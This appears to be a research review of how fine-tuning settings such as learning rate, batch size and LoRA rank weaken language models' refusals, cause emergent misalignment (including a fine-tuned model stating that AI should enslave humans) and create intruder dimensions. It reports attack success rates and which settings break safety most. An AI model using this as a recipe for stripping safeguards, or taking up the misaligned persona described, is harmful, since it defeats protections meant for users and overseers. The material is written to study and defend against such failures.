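In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in a more extreme setting. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 100 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen because their gradients were unusually large and their answers were not too short. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples, and 3.71 after training on the selected ones.

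Raising the learning rate increased harmfulness, which reached a plateau at rates above about 0.00005. The paper suggests a more conservative rate as a simple defense. A sweep confined to high learning rates could miss the effect of learning rate, because all its runs would be on the plateau and look about equally unsafe.

In a follow-up experiment, Guan and colleagues took a model that the selected examples had already made harmful and trained it on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its average harmfulness rating afterward was 3.39 with a learning rate of 0.000005, 3.20 with 0.000008 and 2.78 with 0.00002. A higher rate removed more of the newly learned harmfulness, just as it removes more safety training from a safe model, so it seems to increase forgetting of earlier training in general.

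The evidence on batch size is less consistent. Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches and found that more gradient accumulation lowered the ASR. With the 100 selected examples, however, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 rather than at the smallest size. When Guan and colleagues mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches again led to more harmfulness. The results are hard to compare partly because changing the batch size at a fixed number of passes also changes the number of training steps. Five passes over 100 examples take 250 steps with batches of 2 and 25 steps with batches of 20.

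### A small grid of ranks and learning rates

These sweeps used full fine-tuning, so they had no LoRA rank to vary. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varies LoRA rank and learning rate together in a small grid. The paper tests a defense for open-weight models, but the grid also includes a baseline model with ordinary safety training.

The baseline started as Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on Alpaca and then on safe answers to harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K math problems, then tested it on three sets of harmful requests. The ASR was the share of answers that received the highest possible harmfulness score from Qwen3-Max. The table gives the average over the three sets.

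| Learning rate | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| 0.00005 | 67.5% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

At both ranks, raising the learning rate fivefold turned a model that almost never gave a fully harmful answer into one that usually did. Raising the rank fourfold had a much smaller effect, adding 7.6 points at the lower learning rate and 6.4 at the higher one.

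Even the small effect of rank may come from a stronger update. If the scaling factor γ was the same at both ranks, the theory of Chen and colleagues implies that quadrupling the rank changes a layer's output about as much as multiplying the learning rate by two to four. The rank-128 run at a learning rate of 0.00001 would then resemble a rank-32 run at 0.00002 to 0.00004. Its ASR of 8.9% lies between the two rank-32 results, as this explanation predicts, but four results are too few to test it properly.

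The grid also shows how using the same learning rate for both methods can make LoRA look safe. At a learning rate of 0.00001, full fine-tuning had an ASR of 51.1%, compared with 1.3% for rank-32 LoRA. But LoRA generally needs a learning rate at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, so its runs at 0.00001 probably learned very little. Most of the gap disappeared at 0.00005.

These results need a different interpretation from those for Dolly or Alpaca because a fifth of the training examples were harmful, so the model was being trained to answer harmful requests. A low ASR may therefore mean that the model had not yet learned from the new data, rather than that it had kept its safety training while learning something else. The mathematics scores are compatible with this. With the lower learning rate, GSM8K accuracy was 16.0% at both ranks, which could mean that neither adapter had changed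 the model much. With the higher rate, accuracy was only 9.0% at rank 32 and 10.4% at rank 128, so the stronger updates did not improve mathematics either.

In full fine-tuning, the ASR rose from 51.1% at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 57.3% at 0.00002 and 79.9% at 0.00005, then dipped to 70.2% at 0.0001. It stopped rising at around the same learning rate as harmfulness did in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, though the models and data were different. The ASR also fell as batch size increased, from 51.1% with the default batches of 4 to 37.4% with batches of 8 and 31.9% with batches of 16. If all the runs lasted the usual 2,000 steps, fewer steps can't explain this decline.

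Replacing AdamW with Muon in full fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 7.1%. This could be because Muon's updates spread more evenly over the available directions, or because a learning rate chosen for AdamW was too low for Muon.

### LoRA on harmless tasks

For LoRA on harmless data, the broadest experiment is the one by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. They trained four chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on five datasets:

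- Alpaca, the general instructions;
- GSM8K, the mathematics problems;
- Science10k, science questions with worked reasoning;
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter;
- BoolQ, questions about a passage that the model answers with "True" or "False".

For each combination of model and dataset, the sweep used ranks 16 and 64, with adapters either on all the linear layers or only on the query and value matrices in attention, for a total of 80 runs. Each run made five passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and α equal to the rank. Every checkpoint was tested on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judged the answers.

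Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8B models were about as harmful as they had been at the start. Llama-3.2-1B was the only model whose average harmfulness increased. Qwen3-4B started with a high rate of harmful answers and generally became safer.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard marked as harmful. For each model and dataset, it uses the LoRA checkpoint with the best accuracy on the new task, which is the one a practitioner would probably keep.

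| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Apart from the two Qwen results on ARC, the increases are small, and several models became safer. These effects are milder than those in the early experiments on Llama 2. An experiment that stops after one pass may therefore measure a model near its least safe point.

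The apparent recovery depends partly on how researchers define safety. On Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a judge that checks only whether the model complied with the request, not whether the content was dangerous. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance generally rose. Fraser and colleagues had earlier used the same compliance judge on Alpaca and Dolly and saw no recovery over five passes, as compliance either kept rising or stayed elevated.

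A model can comply without giving a harmful answer, especially if it is small. Fraser and colleagues ran a separate toxicity test on answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral-7B's answers became more toxic on average, but Llama-3.2-1B's changed less. The compliance judge marked both models' answers to one request as fulfilling it, although Llama's answer was essentially harmless.

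The experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues does not establish the effect of rank. Their curves average over the two ranks and the two choices of target modules, so they don't show which adapters were safer. Separate curves for each rank would still be hard to interpret. α was equal to the rank and the learning rate was fixed, so the rank-64 adapters would also have made stronger updates.

### One-letter answers and other judging errors

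The high safety scores for the Qwen models trained on ARC are largely a measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to reply with one letter, and it may keep doing so when the prompt isn't a multiple-choice question. If asked how to poison someone, such a model might reply "C", which a judge of harmful content should mark as safe because it contains no useful instructions.

Llama Guard often labeled these answers unsafe. For example, the 8B Llama model trained on BoolQ responded "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labeled the answer harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this probably happens because such pairs of prompts and answers are very different from those in Llama Guard's training data. The fine-tuned model has lost the ability to answer normally, and Llama Guard's labels wrongly count this as a loss of safety.

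A search for refusal phrases makes the same error automatically. Under the rule that Kim and colleagues used, the reply "C" would count as a successful attack because it contains no apology or warning. The rule can also miss harmful answers. Its list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", so an answer that called something illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe.

To catch incoherent answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each model's replies to the safety questions. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness scores. They recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, and suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, for instance as multiple-choice questions, to test the model the way people will use it.

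However, researchers can't relabel every short answer as safe, because even a one-word answer can comply with a harmful request. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 examples with one-token answers and then asked it to recommend an addictive medicine. It replied with the name of an illegal drug. Across their experiments, training on very short answers made the model much more harmful and less useful.

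Judges can also disagree about ordinary answers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that the fully fine-tuned baseline had an ASR of 51.1% with Qwen3-Max as the judge, but between 13.5% and 21.6% with four other judge models. On one set of requests, a human rater agreed with 42 of the 54 answers that Qwen3-Max had marked as harmful. The grid of ranks and learning rates is still useful for comparing settings under one judge, but its absolute percentages could be far too high.

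The 6.4-point gap between ranks 32 and 128 at the higher learning rate could be partly due to chance, since it is smaller than the nine-point range Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds. Scores also varied when they evaluated the same fine-tuned models five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random. This spread was generally wider than for the original models.

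### LoRA compared with other methods

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, LoRA was safer than full fine-tuning with default settings. After training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR on ordinary harmful requests of 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick the model into answering, the figures were 44.4% and 57.5%. But full fine-tuning with tuned settings had an ASR of 4.6% on the ordinary requests, almost as low as LoRA's. LoRA's score on harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%. Much of LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning with default settings may therefore come from a gentler update rather than from its low rank.

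Comparisons with other methods that train few parameters are useful because these methods change the model in very different ways. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared LoRA with three of them:

- IA3 multiplies some of the model's internal values by learned factors.
- Prompt tuning adds trained vectors to the start of the input and leaves the model's weights alone.
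- P-tuning is a more elaborate version of prompt tuning.

One study trained 235 variants of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, and tested them on eleven categories of harmful requests. LoRA and IA3 were generally safer than the two prompt-based methods, which more often reduced safety. Safety also depended heavily on the original model. Llama 3 was fairly stable, Qwen2.5 improved slightly, Gemma declined most steeply and Mistral varied the most. Another 96 models trained on programming did not differ significantly in safety from matched models trained on conversations.

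Prompt tuning can make a model less safe even though ΔW is zero for every matrix, which is hard to explain by changes to the weights alone. The trained prompt vectors change the activations that the original weights receive and produce. This suggests that researchers should look at changes in activations as well as distances between weights.

IA3 is informative about rank. Multiplying each output of a matrix W by its own factor replaces W with DW, where D is a diagonal matrix containing those factors. The update is then

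ΔW = (D − I)W

where I is the identity matrix. This update can have full rank, even though training adjusts only one number per output. If high rank were dangerous in itself, IA3 should have been among the least safe methods, but Taraghi and colleagues found it among the safer ones. The comparison is loose, since the methods also differ in how strongly they change the model and how much they learn. It does suggest that a high-rank update can be fairly safe if its form is restricted enough.

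The choice of settings within LoRA matters to more people than the choice between LoRA and its alternatives. Taraghi and colleagues collected the configuration files of almost 50,000 adapters from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and found that about 96% of the adapters used LoRA.

### The evidence for learning rate and for rank

Of the settings tested in these experiments, learning rate has the strongest evidence of an effect on refusal. Higher rates weakened refusals in both Llama and Qwen models, and with ordinary data, specially selected harmless data and partly harmful data. In the Qwen grid, a fivefold increase in learning rate raised the ASR by at least 65 points, while a fourfold increase in rank raised it by less than 8.

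That evidence does not directly cover LoRA training on harmless data, the most common situation. Kim and colleagues and Guan and colleagues swept the learning rate in full fine-tuning, and the Qwen grid used partly harmful data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on harmless data, but each group used a single learning rate. The learning rate probably still matters in LoRA, since it also affects how far adapters move the weights, but the size of its effect on refusals there is much less certain.

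Very few studies seem to compare safety across ranks while retuning the learning rate for each rank. The Qwen grid did not retune it, since it used the same two learning rates at both ranks. For Vishnubhotla and colleagues' setup, the theory of Chen and colleagues suggests comparing rank 16 at a learning rate of 0.0002 with rank 64 at about 0.0001.

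## Adapter rank and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage safety without making a model answer harmful requests more often. Researchers have studied how rank affects this kind of damage more directly than how it affects refusals, and in some of their experiments the lowest ranks did the most harm.

### A broader failure than lost refusals

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not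 have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching.

The eight questions make the problem look more common than it is, because the researchers picked them for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A model that has forgotten its refusals will explain how to make a bomb but still answer ordinary questions sensibly. Emergent misalignment is nearly the reverse. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, but answered innocent questions as if they had a malicious character. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show this broad misbehavior. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found little change on the StrongREJECT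 requests in models with this kind of misalignment.

The attack success rate can therefore miss emergent misalignment entirely. Most studies instead have a judge model score each answer to the innocent questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence.

### The capacity argument

The open-weight models in the first experiments all used LoRA, and *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of questions from the same researchers, included what would happen with other ranks or with full fine-tuning. Cundy (2025), of the safety research group FAR.AI, suggested in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that LoRA might be part of the cause. The argument goes like this:

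1. To write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, the model needs new features specific to that task.
2. The model can already represent a malicious character, which would write insecure code and also do many other harmful things.
3. A low-rank adapter has little room to build new features, but it can easily amplify a character that the model already represents.
4. Training therefore amplifies the character, and the misbehavior spreads to topics that were never in the data.

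The algebra of a rank-1 adapter helps show why this is plausible. Its update is ΔW = γbaᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, this changes the layer's output by γ(aᵀx)b. The change is always along b, and only its size and sign depend on x. If b points toward the malicious character, every input with a large, positive aᵀx pushes the model that way.

Even a rank-1 adapter could in principle stay narrow, if aᵀx were large for coding requests and near zero for everything else. But the training data contains only coding requests, so the loss does not penalize an update for affecting other topics. The argument therefore depends on which solution is easiest for training to find, as well as on which solutions the adapter can represent.

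Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks. Very low-rank adapters would learn too little to change the model much, and very high-rank adapters would have enough capacity to learn the narrow skill without making the model as misaligned.

### FAR.AI's sweep of 18 ranks

To test the prediction, Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each rank. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, so larger adapters learned the task better. Average misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell at higher ranks, as predicted.

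The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions, about the model's wish and making a quick buck. Some of the other questions showed different patterns. Because of memory limits, Cundy had to store the model's weights at 4-bit precision for ranks above 192 and could not do full fine-tuning. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which a lack of capacity can't easily explain.

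The fall in misalignment at high ranks could be partly an artifact of the judging. Models that had learned the task better answered ordinary questions with code more often, and the judge tended to rate those answers as incoherent. Answers rated incoherent could not count as misaligned, whatever they contained.

The smallest adapters may have caused little misalignment because their updates were weak, rather than because they had few directions. The original recipe used α = 64 with the rsLoRA multiplier, γ = α/√r. If α stayed at 64 for every rank, the product γr was 16 times larger at rank 512 than at rank 2.

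### From rank 1 to full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, made the comparison with full fine-tuning that Cundy could not. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, in both its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples. As a control, they trained it on 6,000 secure answers.

The main LoRA runs used rank 32, α = 64 with rsLoRA scaling, and adapters on all the linear layers. The learning rate was 0.00001 for these runs and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Each run made one pass over the data. Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 answers to the eight unrelated questions and measured the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned. Their judge, a Qwen3 model, agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of a test sample.

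With the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. With the pretrained model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. The difference held across four random seeds. LoRA training on secure code produced almost no misalignment.

A poorly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, although the two methods used different rates. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and for one to three passes, and at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. To check whether the fully fine-tuned models only looked safe because they kept answering in code, they prompted a fully fine-tuned Qwen coding model to reason in words first. About 90% of its answers were then prose, but at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

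They also trained LoRA adapters at four ranks, with one seed each.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment fell with each increase in rank, from about 83 misaligned answers at rank 1 to about 10 at rank 64. The rank-32 run gives some idea of the noise, since its rate was 5.1%, compared with an average of 3.4% in the main experiment. A difference of that size could reverse the order of neighboring ranks but would not remove the overall drop.

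Weak updates cannot explain this pattern. If α was the same at every rank, γr was eight times larger at rank 64 than at rank 1, so the adapter with the strongest update caused the least misalignment. The last column only weakly supports the idea that larger adapters stored the narrow skill better, because the rate of insecure code rose unevenly with rank and stayed low.

Cundy's results at low ranks conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's. One sweep found little misalignment at rank 2 and a peak near rank 50, while the other found the most misalignment at rank 1 and very little at rank 64. The sweeps used different models and prompts. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text, and when they switched to the model's usual chat format, the misalignment rate after LoRA training fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. It isn't clear whether either difference could reverse the trend.

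### Drift toward a misaligned persona

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the malicious character in the model's activations. They computed a persona direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but from misaligned and aligned answers instead of harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured drift, which is the change that fine-tuning made to the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts. Finally, they computed the cosine between the drift and the persona direction. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite.

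The cosine with the persona direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Two random directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so these values are larger in magnitude than chance would typically produce. Low-rank training on insecure code therefore moved the model toward the persona direction, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

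The negative cosine seems to reflect a general effect of full fine-tuning on these models, since full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona direction by almost the same amount. The positive cosine is more informative because it did not appear after LoRA training on secure code. However, Drake and Eberstadt had estimated the persona direction from models misaligned by LoRA training, which may make it more likely to show up in the LoRA runs.

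The weight updates show a similar contrast. In the instruction-tuned model, the LoRA update from training on insecure code had 3.7 times as much of its effect along the persona direction as a random update of the same size. The figure was 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset.

Full fine-tuning does not behave like LoRA at a very high rank. Drake and Eberstadt took the full fine-tuning update and kept only its strongest singular directions. The cosine with the persona direction stayed negative no matter how many they kept, and was −0.12 when they kept one. So compressing a full update to rank 1 is quite different from training a rank-1 adapter, which may also add intruder dimensions.

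They tried to test the size of the update separately by adding L2 regularization to full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed at or below about 1.1% with every penalty, which they took as evidence that the structure of the update matters more than its size. But even the weakest penalty reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%. The penalized models had hardly learned the task, so they would have been unlikely to learn a shortcut for it.

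### Smaller models and other kinds of bad advice

The effect of rank did not appear in smaller models. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment at the same four ranks with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment was no higher than about 2% at any rank. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger at these sizes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained the 14B model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The teaching version produced slightly more misalignment (4.5–8.0%) than the original (1.8–5.2%).

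Other model families are also less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code with rank-32 adapters. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds.

The type of harmful data matters too. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. This happened even though full fine-tuning does not limit rank. Drake and Eberstadt did not train LoRA adapters on the medical data, so it is unknown which method would cause more misalignment there.

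Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is close to general misbehavior, so any method of learning it tends to produce broad misalignment. They suggest that insecure code is further away, and that a model with enough capacity can learn it separately from general misbehavior. They couldn't measure this distance well, and it probably differs between models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code.

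### Misalignment from a single direction

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) presents small, controlled examples of misaligned models for other researchers to study. In the simplest version, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause misalignment. Rao and colleagues repeated this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and found that both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters on every target module produced misalignment.

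Rao and colleagues scaled the rank-1 adapter's update much more than the rank-32 adapter's. At rank 1 they set α to 256, which gives a γ of 256. At rank 32 they used α = 64, which gives a γ of 2, or about 11 with rsLoRA scaling. The rank-1 run also had twice the learning rate. One direction can therefore be enough to misalign a model, at least when the update along it is strong.

*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) describes adapters of rank 4 or 32 on a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Changing just that layer could produce toxic answers to unrelated questions.

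However, full fine-tuning can spread the harmful change over many directions, even though adapters trained on similar data can produce misalignment with only one. Drake and Eberstadt took the update from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and restored its singular directions a few at a time, starting with the strongest. Misalignment rose gradually as they restored more.

### Testing the shortcut

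If a low-rank adapter amplifies the malicious persona because this is an easy way to reduce the training loss, moving the model's activations along the persona direction should reduce that loss. Drake and Eberstadt found that, before fine-tuning, the slope of the loss on insecure code was −0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was only −0.004, as we would expect if the model had learned to write insecure code in some other way. But before fine-tuning, the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the reduction in loss may be unrelated to insecurity.

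Drake and Eberstadt tested the shortcut more directly by blocking it. They removed the persona direction from the activations throughout rank-32 training, then put it back for the evaluation. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model wrote insecure code nearly as often with the persona direction removed (8.0%) as with the random one removed (10.4%). This is good evidence that an adapter can learn the narrow task with less of the broad misbehavior, although they ran each condition only once.

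Nadaf's results fit this less well. Removing a small set of persona directions from the 14B model during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, and the model found no separate way to learn it. Pushing against the persona direction can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

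Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning switches on a general malicious persona. They found that prompts closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations, drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. In one model, the misalignment direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice and −0.04 with the direction from insecure code.

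That result counts against the idea that any harmful data will amplify the same malicious character. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the persona directions from different datasets overlapped only partly. A weaker version of the capacity argument could still hold, since it only requires some existing feature that makes the training data easier to fit and also affects other topics.

The timing of misalignment fits the argument less well. If an adapter misaligned the model because it lacked the capacity to learn the narrow skill, misalignment should appear before the model had mastered that skill. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models throughout training with rank-32 adapters. In the seven insecure-code runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Rank 32 therefore seems to be enough to learn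 most of the task before misalignment appears.

The capacity argument may still hold for rank 1 or 2, where no one seems to have measured the same sequence. An adapter might also first learn what it can of the skill, then reduce the remaining loss by amplifying broader features. But medical advice was again different, with misalignment appearing on average when the model had learned only 39% of the task.

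### Why lower rank is not always safer

A user might choose a low rank because low-rank adapters tend to preserve more of the model's general knowledge. The same choice could worsen emergent misalignment if the training data contain a hidden flaw, as in the experiment by Drake and Eberstadt.

If a few directions already have a broad effect on behavior, even a rank-1 adapter can reach them. A higher rank gives training other ways to fit the data, but training may not use them. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced emergent misalignment.

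Weakening the update may reduce misalignment more reliably than changing its rank. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. OpenAI has not disclosed what kind of fine-tuning its service uses, so the experiment cannot show how the effect depends on rank.

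## Singular-value analysis of adapters: intruder dimensions

Comparing a weight matrix's singular values and directions before and after fine-tuning shows what an adapter did to it more directly than rank or learning rate does. Studies using this method have found that LoRA often adds a few strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, which seem to cause part of the model's forgetting. Almost all of these studies measure the loss of general ability, so it is much less clear whether intruder dimensions also weaken refusals.

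### The cosine test

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked for intruders by decomposing both the original matrix W and the fine-tuned matrix W′. They computed the cosine between each of the ten strongest output directions of W′ and every output direction of W. They counted a direction of W′ as an intruder if its largest cosine was below a cutoff, such as 0.5.

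A direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of W's singular vectors even though together they span the whole space. Its squared cosines with them must add up to 1, but that total can be divided among all of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a cosine of just 1/64 (about 0.016) with every singular vector. An intruder is therefore a new mixture of many old directions, and the fine-tuned matrix acts strongly along it.

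### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks and examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama 2. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them and instead made small changes to the existing strong directions. The intruders grew gradually during LoRA training, moving up the list of singular values.

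In one case, Llama 2 trained on code, the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on how many singular vectors were examined. The two methods produced similar numbers of new directions when the count included more than the ten strongest.

In a learning-rate sweep on RoBERTa with rank-8 adapters, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, measured by loss on pretraining text, but similar final accuracy on the new task. The Spearman correlation between the number of intruders and the pretraining loss was 0.97, where 1 means identical rank order. For the Llama 2 models it was 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task for either RoBERTa or Llama 2.

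LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both learned the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, the LoRA models with many intruder dimensions forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. LoRA also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated from task to task, and the lowest ranks lost the most accuracy on earlier tasks.

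*VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in LoRA models trained on several language-understanding tasks. It reports that a layer can have a moderate number of very strong intruders or many weak ones, so a count alone can be misleading.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruder dimensions at high ranks and suggested that low rank itself helps to create them. But in their RoBERTa experiments, they changed the learning rate along with the rank. They set α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the rank-64 adapters trained at 1/64 of the learning rate of the rank-1 adapters. The lower learning rate could explain much of the decline in intruder dimensions.

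The same problem may affect the comparison between α = 8 and α = 2r. With α fixed at 8, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank and the models forgot more, although they learned the new tasks about equally well. If the product of α and the learning rate was still 0.0024, the learning rate for the rank-64 adapters was 16 times as high with α = 8 as with α = 2r.

### Shrinking the intruders

A higher learning rate strengthens the whole update, so the correlation with forgetting doesn't show that intruders cause it. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the intruders after training. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and replaced W′ with

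W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension, while λ = 1 leaves it unchanged. The table gives some of the results. Forgetting here means how much fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text.

| Model and training data | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
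| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2, code | 64 | 0.5 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

Shrinking the intruder dimensions slightly usually reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. Shrinking them strongly could substantially reduce that performance, as it did for mathematics at rank 16. Strengthening them by 50% in RoBERTa increased forgetting but left accuracy on the new task fairly level.

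As a control, shrinking a neighboring singular vector that came from pretraining increased forgetting. This control is weak because shrinking a pretrained direction damages something the model already relied on, while shrinking an intruder moves the weights back toward the original model. A better comparison would shrink some other part of ΔW by the same amount. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the benefit of shrinking intruders comes from a weaker update.

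### The strength at which an intruder appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues gave a rough condition under which adding a random direction to W creates an intruder: the direction must be stronger than W's largest singular value. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives, in five steps, a more precise threshold for each matrix.

1. Start with a rank-1 update, θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and θ is the strength.

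2. Find the singular values of W + θuvᵀ. They satisfy an exact equation that involves θ, the singular values σᵢ of W, and the cosines of u and v with W's singular vectors.

3. Assume that u and v are in generic position, which means that they are unrelated to W's singular vectors, as random directions would be. In a space of n dimensions, each squared cosine is then about 1/n. The terms that multiply a cosine for u by a cosine for v have random signs, so they cancel. For a singular value z above the original spectrum, the equation becomes D(z) = 1/θ², where

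 D(z) = φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

 φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Here p is the number of singular values of W, and c is the matrix's smaller dimension divided by its larger one. D depends only on W.

4. Above the largest singular value σ₁, D(z) falls steadily toward zero as z increases. The equation therefore has a solution above a chosen point z₀ only if 1/θ² is smaller than D(z₀). This means that θ has to exceed

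 θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2)

A weaker update only slightly shifts the existing singular values, while a stronger one produces a new singular value above the rest, with a singular vector partly aligned with u.

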